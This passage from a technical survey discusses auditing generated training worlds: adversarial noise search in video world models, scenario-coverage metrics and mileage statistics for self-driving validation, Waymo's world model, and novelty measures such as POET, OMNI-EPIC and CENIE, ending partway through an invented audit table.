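A search can also work directly on a video generator. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, use models that predict what a car's or robot's cameras will see after a given series of actions. If the earlier frames and the actions stay fixed, the starting noise determines the whole video, so searching over noise means searching over possible futures. Their method, StressDream, works as follows:

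1. Generate a video from random noise.
2. Ask a vision-language model whether the target event, such as a collision, happens in it. The score is ln P(yes) − ln P(no).
3. Calculate how the video would have to change to raise the score, and shift the noise in that direction.
4. Repeat for 10 or 20 steps, and keep the highest-scoring video.

On five driving cases with rare events such as collisions, 20 search steps produced videos that matched the target event better than the best of 40 random samples, according to a Gemini model not used in the search. The 20 steps take about 30 minutes on one processor, while 40 random samples would take 40 to 80 minutes. The comparison is encouraging but very small, and it used short clips with fixed actions rather than worlds an agent can explore.

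Finding failures can be useful even when nobody knows how often they occur. In tests with a robot arm, StressDream raised the share of known failures that appeared in the generated videos from 54% to 94%. The researchers then trained the robot on successful demonstrations, giving a tenth of the usual weight to those that StressDream could turn into failures. The robot's success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

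StressDream does not give a probability for what it finds. Its search moves towards a target, so the final noise is not a random draw from a known proposal and has no importance weight. Even a random proposal would be hard to use, because the noise for one driving video has 921,600 numbers. Shifting the average of every number by just 0.01 would make the weights typically vary by a factor of about 15,000 in either direction, and a few samples would dominate the estimate.

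### Implausible finds

A search can also raise its score by moving the noise to values that practically never occur, where the model may produce nonsense. If the noise consists of 921,600 random numbers from a standard bell curve, its length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is nearly always within about 2 of 960. Seo and colleagues penalise noise that departs from this length or contains regular patterns.

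StressDream tested the penalty on a simulated toy car whose steering sometimes reverses at random. For each series of actions, 10,000 runs of the true simulation checked whether the car could enter a forbidden zone. With the penalty, StressDream identified most of the dangerous series and seldom raised a false alarm. Without it, the search often produced failures for series that were safe in the true simulation.

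The penalty helps keep the search within what the generator can plausibly produce, but a generator can still produce physically impossible things. Seo and colleagues also warn that the score sometimes rises without any meaningful change in the video. Someone therefore has to check each find, preferably with a judge that the search didn't use.

The opposite problem occurs when a possible event is missing from the model. A driving model that had not trained on collisions could not produce convincing ones even with steering, and in one example the other car disappeared. A designer who wants an agent to practise avoiding collisions would need to know this before training it.

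### Ordinary inputs that break a world model

*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) searches the permitted starting positions and actions, without altering any noise, for those that make a world model's predictions badly wrong. It checks the predictions against the real environment. In one case, changing only where the agent started raised the error in its predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels.

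BasinLens, a search method, uses a statistical model to guess where errors will be large, and also changes one setting at a time near the worst cases found so far. The main test used PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Each search could try 64 of the 12,016 permitted inputs. BasinLens found an error above a fixed threshold in 35 of 64 searches, a standard method in 26, and random search in 7. The difference between BasinLens and the standard method could be due to chance.

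Random search was the least successful of the three, but its results can also be used to estimate frequency. Seven successes in 64 searches suggest that roughly 0.2% of the inputs exceed the threshold. That figure applies only to this list of inputs, each counted equally. As Shi and colleagues put it, "Validity does not imply prevalence," and an agent in training might encounter the bad inputs much more or less often.

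A search that keeps the worst of many noisy measurements will also pick some inputs that scored badly only because of an unlucky seed. Shi and colleagues therefore retested 24 of the inputs they had found on new seeds. These inputs had an average error score of 1.31, only slightly worse than the 1.19 for the default starting position. The result was clearer in a second test, where inputs next to the eight worst averaged 1.25, about twice the 0.61 for inputs next to middling ones. This suggests that bad inputs form regions instead of isolated points.

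In four studies with Atari games, random search or a standard method did better than BasinLens. An auditor should therefore include random search in any comparison of search methods, especially since it takes little work to set up.

### When a search settles on one kind of failure

If a search is scored only on the failures it produces, looking for a second kind of failure doesn't improve its score once it reliably produces the first. Wang and colleagues observed this in the *cross-entropy method*, which repeatedly fits a bell curve to the draws that came closest to a crash and samples from that curve. When the second car came from the north, the first car crashed in 1.3% of this method's draws and 0.5% of the diffusion model's. But the method's nearest-neighbour coverage of the real crashes was only 48%, compared with 90% for the diffusion model.

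The diffusion model also left gaps, with coverage of 43% when the second car came from the west. The researchers could measure coverage because their random simulations had produced over a thousand real crashes for each direction. An auditor who searches for fires because ordinary sampling finds none has no such reference set.

The auditor can still reduce the problem by starting the search from many different prompts and by penalising worlds that resemble earlier finds. Quality-diversity search, described earlier for game levels, could serve the same purpose. Sorting the finds into types before counting them also helps, because 50 worlds with a burning pan then count as one discovery.

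### Reporting a search that finds nothing

An unsuccessful search does not put an upper limit on the rate of fires. The 3/n rule requires independent draws from the generator distribution, so 3,000 search steps without a fire don't show that the rate is below 0.1%. The search may also have covered very little of the space of starting noise. For the driving model, two random sets of starting noise typically lie about 1,360 units apart, and Seo and colleagues report that their search moves much less than that.

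A failed search can still be evidence that the generator can't produce an event, and it is stronger evidence when the search is more reliable. If an auditor starts by giving a 50% chance that the generator can produce a fire, and the search would find such a fire 90% of the time, failing to find one lowers that chance to 9%. If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to 44%.

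The auditor can estimate how often the search succeeds by testing it on rare events that the generator has already produced, such as a cat on the hob, which appeared in 2 of 100,000 kitchens. The test events should resemble fires as closely as possible, because a search that finds cats well may still be poor at finding electrical faults.

For successful searches, Shi and colleagues recommend recording the input that caused the failure, the search budget, the error measure, the result on new seeds and the behaviour of nearby inputs. If a search for a fire is unsuccessful, the report also needs the prompts, the model version, the judge and the result closest to a fire. An invented example is: "We ran 20 searches of 50 steps each, starting from 20 cooking prompts, and found no fire. The same procedure found a cat on the hob in 14 of 20 attempts, and this appears in about 1 in 50,000 kitchens.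 We did not search for electrical fires."

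## How do self-driving developers decide that enough situations have been covered?

An auditor searching for kitchen fires has to decide when to stop. Developers of self-driving cars have faced a similar decision for years, because they have to persuade regulators that a car is ready for situations it has rarely or never encountered. They test a vehicle rather than a world generator, but much of their work consists of listing situations and checking how many the tests have covered.

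### From a written domain to an exact scenario

The list starts from the *operational design domain*, a written description of the conditions in which the developer intends the car to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day. If the domain excludes snow, the car doesn't need testing in snow, but it must stay off the road when snow falls.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe four levels of detail for a driving scenario:

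| Level | Contents | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in ordinary language | A car cuts in ahead on a motorway |
| Abstract | The same description in a form software can read | Vehicle B moves into A's lane, ahead of A |
| Logical | A range for every parameter | B's speed is 80–120 km/h, the gap is 5–40 metres |
| Concrete | An exact value for every parameter | 97 km/h, 12 metres |

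A prompt such as "a kitchen at dinner time" resembles a functional scenario. A video generator turns it directly into a concrete world, so the auditor has no list of parameters and ranges to check.

One logical scenario includes a practically unlimited number of concrete ones, so the share that a developer has tested is always close to zero. A useful coverage score therefore has to count categories instead.

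### Do the recordings cover the domain?

Developers often collect scenarios from recordings of ordinary traffic. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes two kinds of check on such a collection, one comparing it with the domain and the other with the recordings it came from.

To compare it with the domain, the developer chooses a set C of scenario categories, such as "another vehicle cuts in", and a set L of tags taken from the domain description, such as "truck". Let N(l, c) be the number of collected scenarios in category c that have tag l, and let n be the number of examples the developer wants of each combination. Then

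tag coverage = 1 / (n · |L| · |C|) · Σ min(n, N(l, c))

where |L| and |C| are the numbers of tags and categories, and the sum runs over all combinations. Capping each count at n prevents 100,000 examples of one combination from making up for the absence of another. The calculation resembles a check with covering arrays, but it pairs only categories with tags and can require many examples of each pair.

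The researchers tried this on HighD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the self-driving car, and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. They used 18 tags. Here are some of the counts:

| Category | All scenarios | With a truck nearby | With a nearby vehicle changing lane to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
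| Following a vehicle at steady speed | 102,308 | 81,475 | 4,154 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 2,992 | 2,273 | 987 |
| Changing lane with a vehicle behind | 2,156 | 1,915 | 12 |
| Merging into an occupied lane | 819 | 734 | 15 |

Every combination had at least ten examples, so tag coverage is 100% when n, the number of examples needed for full coverage, is 10. When n is 100, a combination with 12 examples counts as only 12% covered. But none of the 18 tags describes weather or light, so even 100% coverage would not show that the recordings include a wet road or a drive at night.

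### Does the list of categories cover the recordings?

A developer can also overlook situations that are in the recordings because no category describes them. Let T be the set of all recorded moments and M(t) the number of scenarios under way at moment t. Then

time coverage = 1 / (n · |T|) · Σ min(n, M(t))

With n = 1, the score is the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario. It was about 75% for HighD. In the other quarter of moments, the car had no other vehicles around it or none that fitted a category. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the score to 100%.

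Broad categories can make the score meaningless. As de Gelder and colleagues point out, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road" would together reach 100% while leaving out what the other drivers did. They therefore also count vehicles. If A is the set of relevant vehicles, such as all those that come within 50 metres, and B is the set of vehicles that play a part in some scenario,

actor coverage = |A ∩ B| / |A|

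A stricter version takes account of time. For each vehicle a, let T_a be the moments when it is relevant and K(a, t) the number of scenarios it belongs to at moment t:

actor-over-time coverage = 1/|A| · Σ_a (1/|T_a|) · Σ_t min(1, K(a, t))

A vehicle that stays close for ten seconds but belongs to a scenario for only four of them counts as 0.4. In the HighD dataset, actor coverage was complete only for vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Coverage was much lower with neighbouring lanes included, partly because no scenario category gave a main role to a vehicle two lanes away.

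Time and actor coverage rise when the software detects manoeuvres that never happened and fall when it misses real ones. Adding rare categories also tends to raise these two scores, but it lowers tag coverage because each new category needs examples with every tag. De Gelder and colleagues do not say how high any of the scores should be.

Time coverage would suit generated kitchens because it doesn't require recordings of real kitchens. An auditor could mark when each situation on the designer's list occurs in a sample of rollouts, then have someone watch the seconds that no item describes. The viewer would probably find unlisted situations, such as a dog asleep on the hob, unless a broad item like "robot crosses the kitchen" already covered those seconds.

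### Cheaper labels

All these scores depend on labels. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) report in *SCOUT* that a person takes 10 to 15 minutes to label one short driving scene. They worked with 90,000 scenes from the self-driving company Nuro and a list of 68 kinds of conflict, such as a car turning across another's path. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes and used it to label another 80,000. They then trained a much smaller network, SCOUT, to reproduce those labels from numbers the car's perception software had already computed.

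The table gives each labeller's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of real conflicts it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Labeller | Average F1 | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision-language model | 0.84 | 69.4 seconds |
| SCOUT | 0.80 | 7.3 seconds |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 0.58 | 2.4 seconds |

At these speeds, the vision-language model would take 80 days to label 100,000 scenes on one processor, and SCOUT would take about eight days. The accuracy figures are less certain than the speeds, because a largely automated program produced the reference labels that Yildiz and colleagues treat as human ones. The scores therefore mostly measure agreement between programs.

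As with covering arrays, a false label can make a missing combination look covered, so someone should check a few of the examples labeled as each rare combination.

### A domain with probabilities

Tag coverage gives every combination equal importance, however often it occurs on the road. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how much the mix of tests can affect a result. Suppose an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the ratio Wiesbrock gives for Germany, four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

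He proposes adding probabilities to the written domain. The developer lists the objects that can occur and their properties, states how common each property is, and describes how some depend on others. For example, rainy days have fewer pedestrians. Software then calculates the probability of each combination, so the developer doesn't have to fill in a huge table by hand. A tester can draw representative cases from this written target distribution.

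The developer can also reuse old tests by reweighting their results to match the domain, as with the reference kitchens earlier.

An average can hide a serious fault even when it is representative. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, an automated train is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the requirement, even though the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. The requirement therefore has to hold for each group separately.

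Wiesbrock's main worked example is automatic train operation, where the relevant area is close to the track and easier to describe than a city street. Someone designing for households would find it much harder to state how often every combination of clutter, pets and people should occur, but even rough frequencies would give an auditor something to test.

### The cost of proof by driving

A car on ordinary roads meets situations at their natural frequencies without anyone having to model them. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of such driving would demonstrate that driverless cars are safe. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This is the 3/n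 limit from the kitchen audit solved for n, 3 / (1.09/100,000,000). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a rate of 1.09 to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

Waymo reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through the end of 2025. Even if there had been no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate that RAND used. Ordinary crashes are common enough to compare much sooner. The Drive describes a study of about 50 million Waymo miles that found fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, but stresses the limitations of the data.

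As with a world generator, a software update also weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

### When scenarios beat miles

Zhao and colleagues show that testing selected scenarios can do worse than random driving. Their argument, adapted from older work on software testing, assumes a car with a single fault that causes a failure in a share q of the scenarios the car would meet on the road. It also assumes that engineers repair the fault completely once they have seen it.

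Random driving through t scenarios misses the fault with probability (1 − q)ᵗ. The expected failure rate afterwards is therefore

after random driving: q(1 − q)ᵗ

For scenario testing, the engineers divide the domain into n logical scenarios and run tᵢ tests in the i-th. If each of those tests reveals the fault with probability dᵢ,

after scenario testing: q · (1 − d₁)^t₁ · (1 − d₂)^t₂ · … · (1 − dₙ)^tₙ

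Suppose the fault is equally easy to find in every logical scenario, so that all the dᵢ equal d. With the same total number of tests, scenario testing is better exactly when d is greater than q, meaning that the engineers' tests are more likely to provoke the fault than ordinary traffic is.

Now suppose the fault occurs in only one logical scenario, which makes up a share s of all driving. A test in that scenario reveals the fault with probability q/s. If the engineers divide their tests equally, the scenario gets t/n of them. For small probabilities, the chance of finding the fault is about

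random driving: tq; scenario testing: (t/n) · (q/s) = tq / (ns)

Scenario testing is therefore better when s is below 1/n, and random driving is better when s is above it. Here is an invented case with 100 logical scenarios, 10,000 tests and a fault that affects one road scenario in 100,000:

| Share of driving in the faulty scenario | Random driving misses the fault | Scenario testing misses the fault |
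|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 20% | 90% | 99.5% |

The same rule applies to generated kitchens. An auditor could check the same number of kitchens from each of the 180 known types. Compared with random sampling, this makes a fault confined to one type easier to find only if that type makes up less than 1/180 of all generated kitchens. It also misses any types that nobody has discovered, which random sampling can still reach.

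Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer either. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many of those could help less than repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years. For the same reason, a coverage score of 100% doesn't tell the developer how often the car will fail. To work that out, the developer still has to weight each logical scenario's failure rate by its share of real driving, as in the weighted total for the kitchen types.

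### Can simulated tests stand in for the road?

Regulators have begun to allow for several kinds of evidence. De Gelder and colleagues describe a framework for assessing automated vehicles by several methods, developed by UNECE, a United Nations body that develops vehicle rules. They list simulation, test tracks and public roads as places to run scenarios. Developers who use simulation still need some evidence that the results would hold on a real road. The standards ISO 34503 and ISO 34504 help developers describe a domain and label scenarios consistently.

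Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates. Let θ̂_s be the estimated rate in simulation and θ̂_r the estimated rate on the road. The simulator passes if

P(|θ̂_s − θ̂_r| < ε) > 1 − α

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and α the permitted chance of exceeding it. In their illustration, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) end in a near miss. With ε at 2 percentage points, the probability is 83%, short of the required 95%. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises it only to 91%, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road tests. An improved simulator with 58 near misses in 2,000 just passes.

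They then suppose that 50,000 runs in the improved simulator put its near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. But the test allowed the simulator and road rates to differ by 2 percentage points, so the road rate could still be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The 500 road tests alone gave a range of about 2% to 5%.

Rare failures are a harder problem because if neither sample contains any, the two estimates agree perfectly, even if the simulator can't reproduce the failure. Equal rates can also come from entirely different failures. Zhao and colleagues accept both points and say that trusting a simulator also requires evidence about its physics and how its makers developed it.

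### The Waymo World Model

Waymo has adapted Genie 3 into a generator for driving scenes, the Waymo World Model. Further training taught it to produce lidar data, which record distances measured by laser, as well as camera images. Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

- *Driving actions.* They can replay a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead when it gave way.
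- *Scene layout.* They can change the road, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- *Language.* They can ask for another time of day, different weather or an entirely new scene.

The layout controls restore part of the logical level that a plain text prompt lacks. A tester could, for example, move a broken-down truck across the road in half-metre steps and test the car at each position.

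Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. The company says it can generate scenes its cars have never recorded because Genie 3 was trained on a large and varied set of videos. Waymo can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what its car's sensors would detect.

The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement contains no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The announcement does not report how often generated scenes follow the requested layout, or how closely the car's behaviour in them matches its behaviour on real roads. A validation of the simulator built on Genie 3 would not automatically apply to a version built on Genie 4.

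Waymo has the recordings to test how well its model simulates ordinary traffic, as DriveOddsBench did for other models, but it has no such recordings for a tornado. The elephant video shows that the model can draw a convincing elephant, but not that the animal would move like a real one when a car approaches.

Zeng and Dong (2026) warn in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that producing more realistic pictures or predicting recorded drives more accurately does not necessarily make driving safer once the car's own actions affect what happens next.

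I think the rare scenes are more useful for finding faults than for proving safety. If the car drives into the generated floodwater, engineers can investigate, and they lose some time if it was a false alarm. If the car handles it well, that may be because the generated water was easier to detect or drive through than real water.

### What carries over to other generated worlds

The designer of a household agent could copy the written domain most easily. A domain such as "Homes on one floor, with up to four people and two pets, at any time of day" would give an auditor tags to count and exclude stairs in advance. An agent meant for any world a prompt can describe has no such boundary, so its designer would have to choose a finite list of situations before a coverage percentage could mean anything.

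Road recordings are harder to replace because they show developers how often situations occur and what happens next. Someone could film a few hundred real kitchens, but the footage would miss most rare accidents. An invented canyon has no real counterpart to film, though an auditor can still compare generated canyons with what the designer asked for.

Driving developers can use accident rates as a standard, and RAND calculated its figure of 275 million miles from one such rate. A designer training a household robot has no comparable standard for how many kitchens with missing walls are too many. The designer could look for one by, for example, training copies of the robot on sets with 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% faulty kitchens, testing every copy in sound kitchens, and finding the share at which performance starts to fall.

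## How is novelty measured when the generator keeps producing new worlds?

Most of the methods so far assume that the generator's distribution stays the same. Some training systems instead request worlds unlike those the generator has already made, so each new world depends on the earlier ones and a single sample can't describe the system. Suppose two generators each make 1,000 kitchens a month, and every month's sample has a Vendi score of 40. One generator may be making the same kitchens every month while the other never repeats one. The auditor has to compare each month's sample with the earlier ones to tell the two generators apart.

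### The novelty score

The usual comparison comes from *novelty search*, an algorithm that rewards candidates only for differing from earlier ones. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) gives the general formula. The algorithm keeps an *archive* of past candidates, here worlds, and gives a new world x the score

novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σ d(x, vᵢ)

where v₁ to v_k are the k most similar worlds in the archive or the current batch, and d is the distance between two worlds.

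Suppose the archive holds three kitchens, with clutter on 10%, 20% and 30% of the counter, and k is 2. A new kitchen with 25% clutter is 5 points from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 5. A kitchen with 90% clutter is 60 and 70 points from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores the average, 65. After that kitchen joins the archive, a second one with 90% clutter scores 30, because its two nearest neighbours are 0 and 60 points away.

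The archive of past worlds can't grow forever, because finding the nearest neighbours takes longer as it grows (Coninx, 2021, *BR-NS*). But if the auditor deletes old worlds to save time, the generator can get high novelty scores by making them again.

### Why random noise scores well

Coninx also warns that nearest-neighbour distances become less meaningful when each item consists of many numbers. In an extreme case, the items are frames of television static, each with 64 by 64 grey pixels of random brightness from 0 to 1. The average squared difference between two random brightnesses is 1/6, so two frames of static are nearly always about √(4,096/6), or 26, units apart. Even in an archive of a million such frames, the nearest ones to a new frame are about 25 units away. By comparison, brightening every pixel in a frame of a kitchen by 0.1 moves it only 6.4 units. A generator rewarded for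 distance from its nearest neighbours would therefore score higher by producing static than by producing kitchens.

A good embedding would probably place all static close together, but random variation in anything the embedding does represent, such as the pattern on the floor tiles, would still count as novelty. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains", and worlds made from any prompt are among the least restricted domains.

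### POET: neither too easy nor too hard

One remedy is to admit a new world only if an agent can learn something in it. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, did this with obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Each course has its own agent, and a score of 230 counts as solving it. POET starts with flat ground and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick courses on which the paired agent scores at least 200.
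2. Change their settings slightly at random, for example by widening the gaps, to make up to 512 new courses.
3. Keep a new course only if a copy of the parent course's agent scores between 50 and 300 on it.
4. Rank the remaining courses by novelty, using the distance between their settings and those of the five most similar courses so far.
5. Going down the ranking, try the other agents on each course, check the limits again with the best of them, and admit the course if it still passes.

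The limits exclude a course so chaotic that the agent makes no progress, but they would not exclude noise that doesn't affect difficulty, such as a random picture behind the agent. POET avoids that problem because its novelty score uses only a few hand-picked settings, such as gap width and stump height.

Wang and colleagues tested POET's range without relying on its novelty score. They drew 3,000 courses at random from three levels of difficulty and measured how far each was from the nearest course that POET had created and solved. These distances were significantly smaller than those for a version that could not move agents between courses, which solved no courses at the hardest level. An auditor could copy this test for any generator with a known list of settings. Genie 3 has no such list. Its nearest equivalent is the prompt, which leaves much of the world unspecified.

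*Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) makes a similar criticism of POET, since one group of settings can produce many different environments. It explains that POET's successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), instead compares environments by how a group of agents ranks in each. If the agents were ten robots, new wallpaper would probably leave their ranking unchanged and so add no novelty, whereas a narrow passage might move the smallest robot to the top. The drawback is that all ten robots have to be trained and tested.

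### OMNI-EPIC: asking a model what is interesting

Limiting the difficulty of tasks still allows endless trivial variations. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions. Each version is learnable, but a thousand of them would teach an agent little. The system therefore uses a language model to judge whether a new task is interesting.

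The system picks a past task at random, retrieves the most similar ones, including some that agents failed to learn, and prompts the model for a new task that is learnable and interesting. The model then writes the environment as Python code for a physics simulator, with a reward and a check for success. A second query compares the finished task with the most similar tasks in the archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. An agent trains on each accepted task. If the agent fails, the model revises the environment a limited number of times. If the agent still fails, the task enters the archive as a failure.

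Faldor and colleagues first ran OMNI-EPIC for 200 rounds without training any agents, assuming that every task was solvable. The three starting tasks had no moving objects, but later ones included moving platforms, levers and deliveries between rooms. To measure variety, they embedded each task's description and code, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and counted how many cells of a grid the tasks filled. OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than a version without the archive and one without the judgements of interest. They report a p-value below 0.05, but they ran each version only three times. The advantage is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than that p-value implies, because the exact form of their test can't give a value below 0.05 with one final score per run, even if every OMNI-EPIC run scores higher than every run it is compared with.

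There were also five shorter runs with training. In the one reported in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1 as uninteresting. The success-checking code matched human viewers' judgments only 72.7% of the time, so the split between learned and failed tasks is uncertain.

To track progress, Faldor and colleagues counted tasks that were suitably difficult, that an agent eventually solved, and that a model judged interesting compared with the tasks already solved. The count kept rising for as long as their resources let them run the system, and OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than both other versions. However, OMNI-EPIC also uses a model's judgement to choose its tasks, so the measure favours it over a version without that step. The grid of embeddings is a more independent check. Faldor and colleagues searched online and found no matches for the environments,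 but they can't rule out that similar ones were in the language model's training data.

### CENIE: novelty in what the agent experiences

Two kitchens can look very different and still lead a robot through the same movements. The method of Teoh and colleagues, *CENIE*, therefore measures what happens to the agent. It records pairs of states and actions from recent training, such as "near the wall, turning left", and fits a mixture of bell curves to them. It then runs the agent in a new environment and computes

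novelty = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(xₜ)

where xₜ is the state and action at step t, n is the number of steps, and p is the probability density that the fitted model assigns to that pair. If every step is ten times less likely under the model, the score rises by ln 10, or 2.3.

The researchers added CENIE to two methods that choose training environments by *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's own. The first, a version of Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), draws new environments at random. The second, ACCEL, makes small edits to earlier ones. Here are some of the results:

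| Method and test | Regret only | With CENIE |
|---|---|---|
| PLR, walker: states and actions covered | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| ACCEL, walker: states and actions covered | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| PLR, mazes much larger than in training: solved | under 10% | close to 50% |
| PLR, 20 unfamiliar racing tracks: average score | 392 | 553 |

The coverage figures are shares of the cells in a two-dimensional t-SNE plot. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the figures are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute amounts. ACCEL with CENIE did better than plain ACCEL on five of six walking tests and about equally well on the sixth. Adding CENIE to ACCEL made little difference on the large mazes.

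Choosing worlds by novelty alone gave mixed results. It raised PLR's average on the racing tracks to 465, but did worse than choosing by regret when ACCEL trained the walker. More varied experience didn't guarantee a better agent either. The PLR agents covered more states and actions than the ACCEL agents but performed worse on new walking courses, probably because ACCEL raises the difficulty more gradually.

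CENIE can still score noise as novelty. Suppose a kitchen has a screen that shows a random one of 1,000 patterns at every step, and the robot's state includes that pattern. Even a model that has learned the odds perfectly gives each pattern a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the screen adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to the novelty score forever. CENIE also discards old experience by design, so that environments the agent hasn't met for a long time count as new again. This may help the agent retain skills, but an auditor could mistake a generator that cycles through old worlds for one that keeps producing new ones.

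### When does a system count as open-ended?

Researchers call a system *open-ended* if it keeps producing new and interesting things without stopping. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define this in terms of an observer who studies the system's products in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error on product T after studying the first t products. The system is open-ended to that observer if it meets two conditions:

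- *Novelty:* for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- *Learnability:* for every T and all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

In the following invented example, a model studies monthly batches of worlds and predicts later batches:

| Batches studied | Error on batch 3 | Error on batch 4 | Error on batch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

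The errors rise from left to right, so later batches are harder to predict, and fall from top to bottom, so studying more history helps. Television static fails the novelty condition because later batches get no harder to predict once the observer knows its distribution. A television that keeps jumping to random, unrelated channels continues to surprise the observer but fails the learnability condition, because past channels don't help predict the next one.

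A generator with fixed weights and a fixed prompt distribution also fails. If its worlds are independent draws, the expected error is the same for the tenth world as for the ten-thousandth. Endless novelty would require changing the prompts or the model. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a learned simulator such as the first Genie, combined with models that score an agent's success, could supply an open-ended series of tasks.

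An audit can only test the conditions over a limited period. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, as open-ended for about a month, until the novelty of its abilities began to level off. They expect POET to stop producing novelty once its agents can solve every possible terrain.

### Is the new information useful?

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They ask whether the agent can keep acquiring information that improves its reward.

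They work with *bandits*, simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts, θ. For each level of expected reward, ρ, they define the *bit-equivalent* as the least information about θ that an agent needs to reach it:

B_ρ = min I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing an action A with expected reward of at least ρ

The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how much the choice of action reflects the unknown facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow in proportion to time.

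This rules out any bandit with a finite number of actions, N, because specifying one of them takes at most log₂ N bits. For example, the earlier agent picks one of four directions each second. If each of its 4^60 one-minute plans counts as one action, at most 120 bits can help it choose between them. The agent might learn far more than that about the world, but the rest can't improve its choice.

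Zhu and Van Roy also construct an open-ended bandit. The agent faces infinitely many yes-or-no options, each with its own unknown value, and its reward is the sum of the values of the options it accepts, plus noise. The average option has negative value, so accepting options blindly loses reward, but there is always another good one to discover.

The two definitions give different results for a generator whose wallpaper follows ever more intricate patterns that an observer can gradually learn. The generator meets Hughes and colleagues' conditions if the observer predicts whole pictures. The patterns would not count under Zhu and Van Roy's definition if the robot's only task is to find the kettle. Hughes and colleagues could partly answer that the observer's error measure determines what is interesting, so an observer who predicts only kettles would ignore the wallpaper. But better predictions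 about kettles do not necessarily raise the robot's reward.

The 2026 definition is more relevant to training an agent, but nobody can yet apply it to a generator like Genie 3. It covers only bandits, in which an action doesn't change the situation the agent faces next, and it requires a stated reward and a probability for every possible θ. The older definition is easier to test, since an auditor can train a predictor on early batches and measure its errors on later ones.

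### Using novelty scores in an audit

All of these scores depend on an observer. Hughes and colleagues note that someone who already knew the perfect strategy for the board game Go would find nothing new in a program that kept improving at it, while an average player would eventually be unable to learn from its moves. With CENIE, the same kitchen can be novel for one robot and familiar to another. An auditor should therefore save the embedding, predictor or robot used for the first batch and score every later batch with the same copy. Otherwise, a change in the score may come from a change in the observer instead of the generator.

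If a judge model and the generator learned from similar data, they may overlook the same things, such as kitchens with counters at wheelchair height. The judge assesses only the worlds it receives, so it won't flag that such kitchens are missing. In the OMNI-EPIC run, the judge rejected only 1 task in 23, which could mean that the proposals were good or that the judge was lenient. An auditor could test for leniency by adding 20 repainted copies of old worlds to the judge's queue. If the judge calls 15 of them interestingly new, its approval is weak evidence of novelty.

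Novelty can also work against the target distribution. Suppose the designer wants clutter in 40% of kitchens throughout training, and the system rewards distance from the archive. Cluttered kitchens score less and less as the archive fills with them, so the system moves on to other kinds. An invented audit might find this:

| Batch of 1,000 kitchens | Average novelty | Cluttered | With a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
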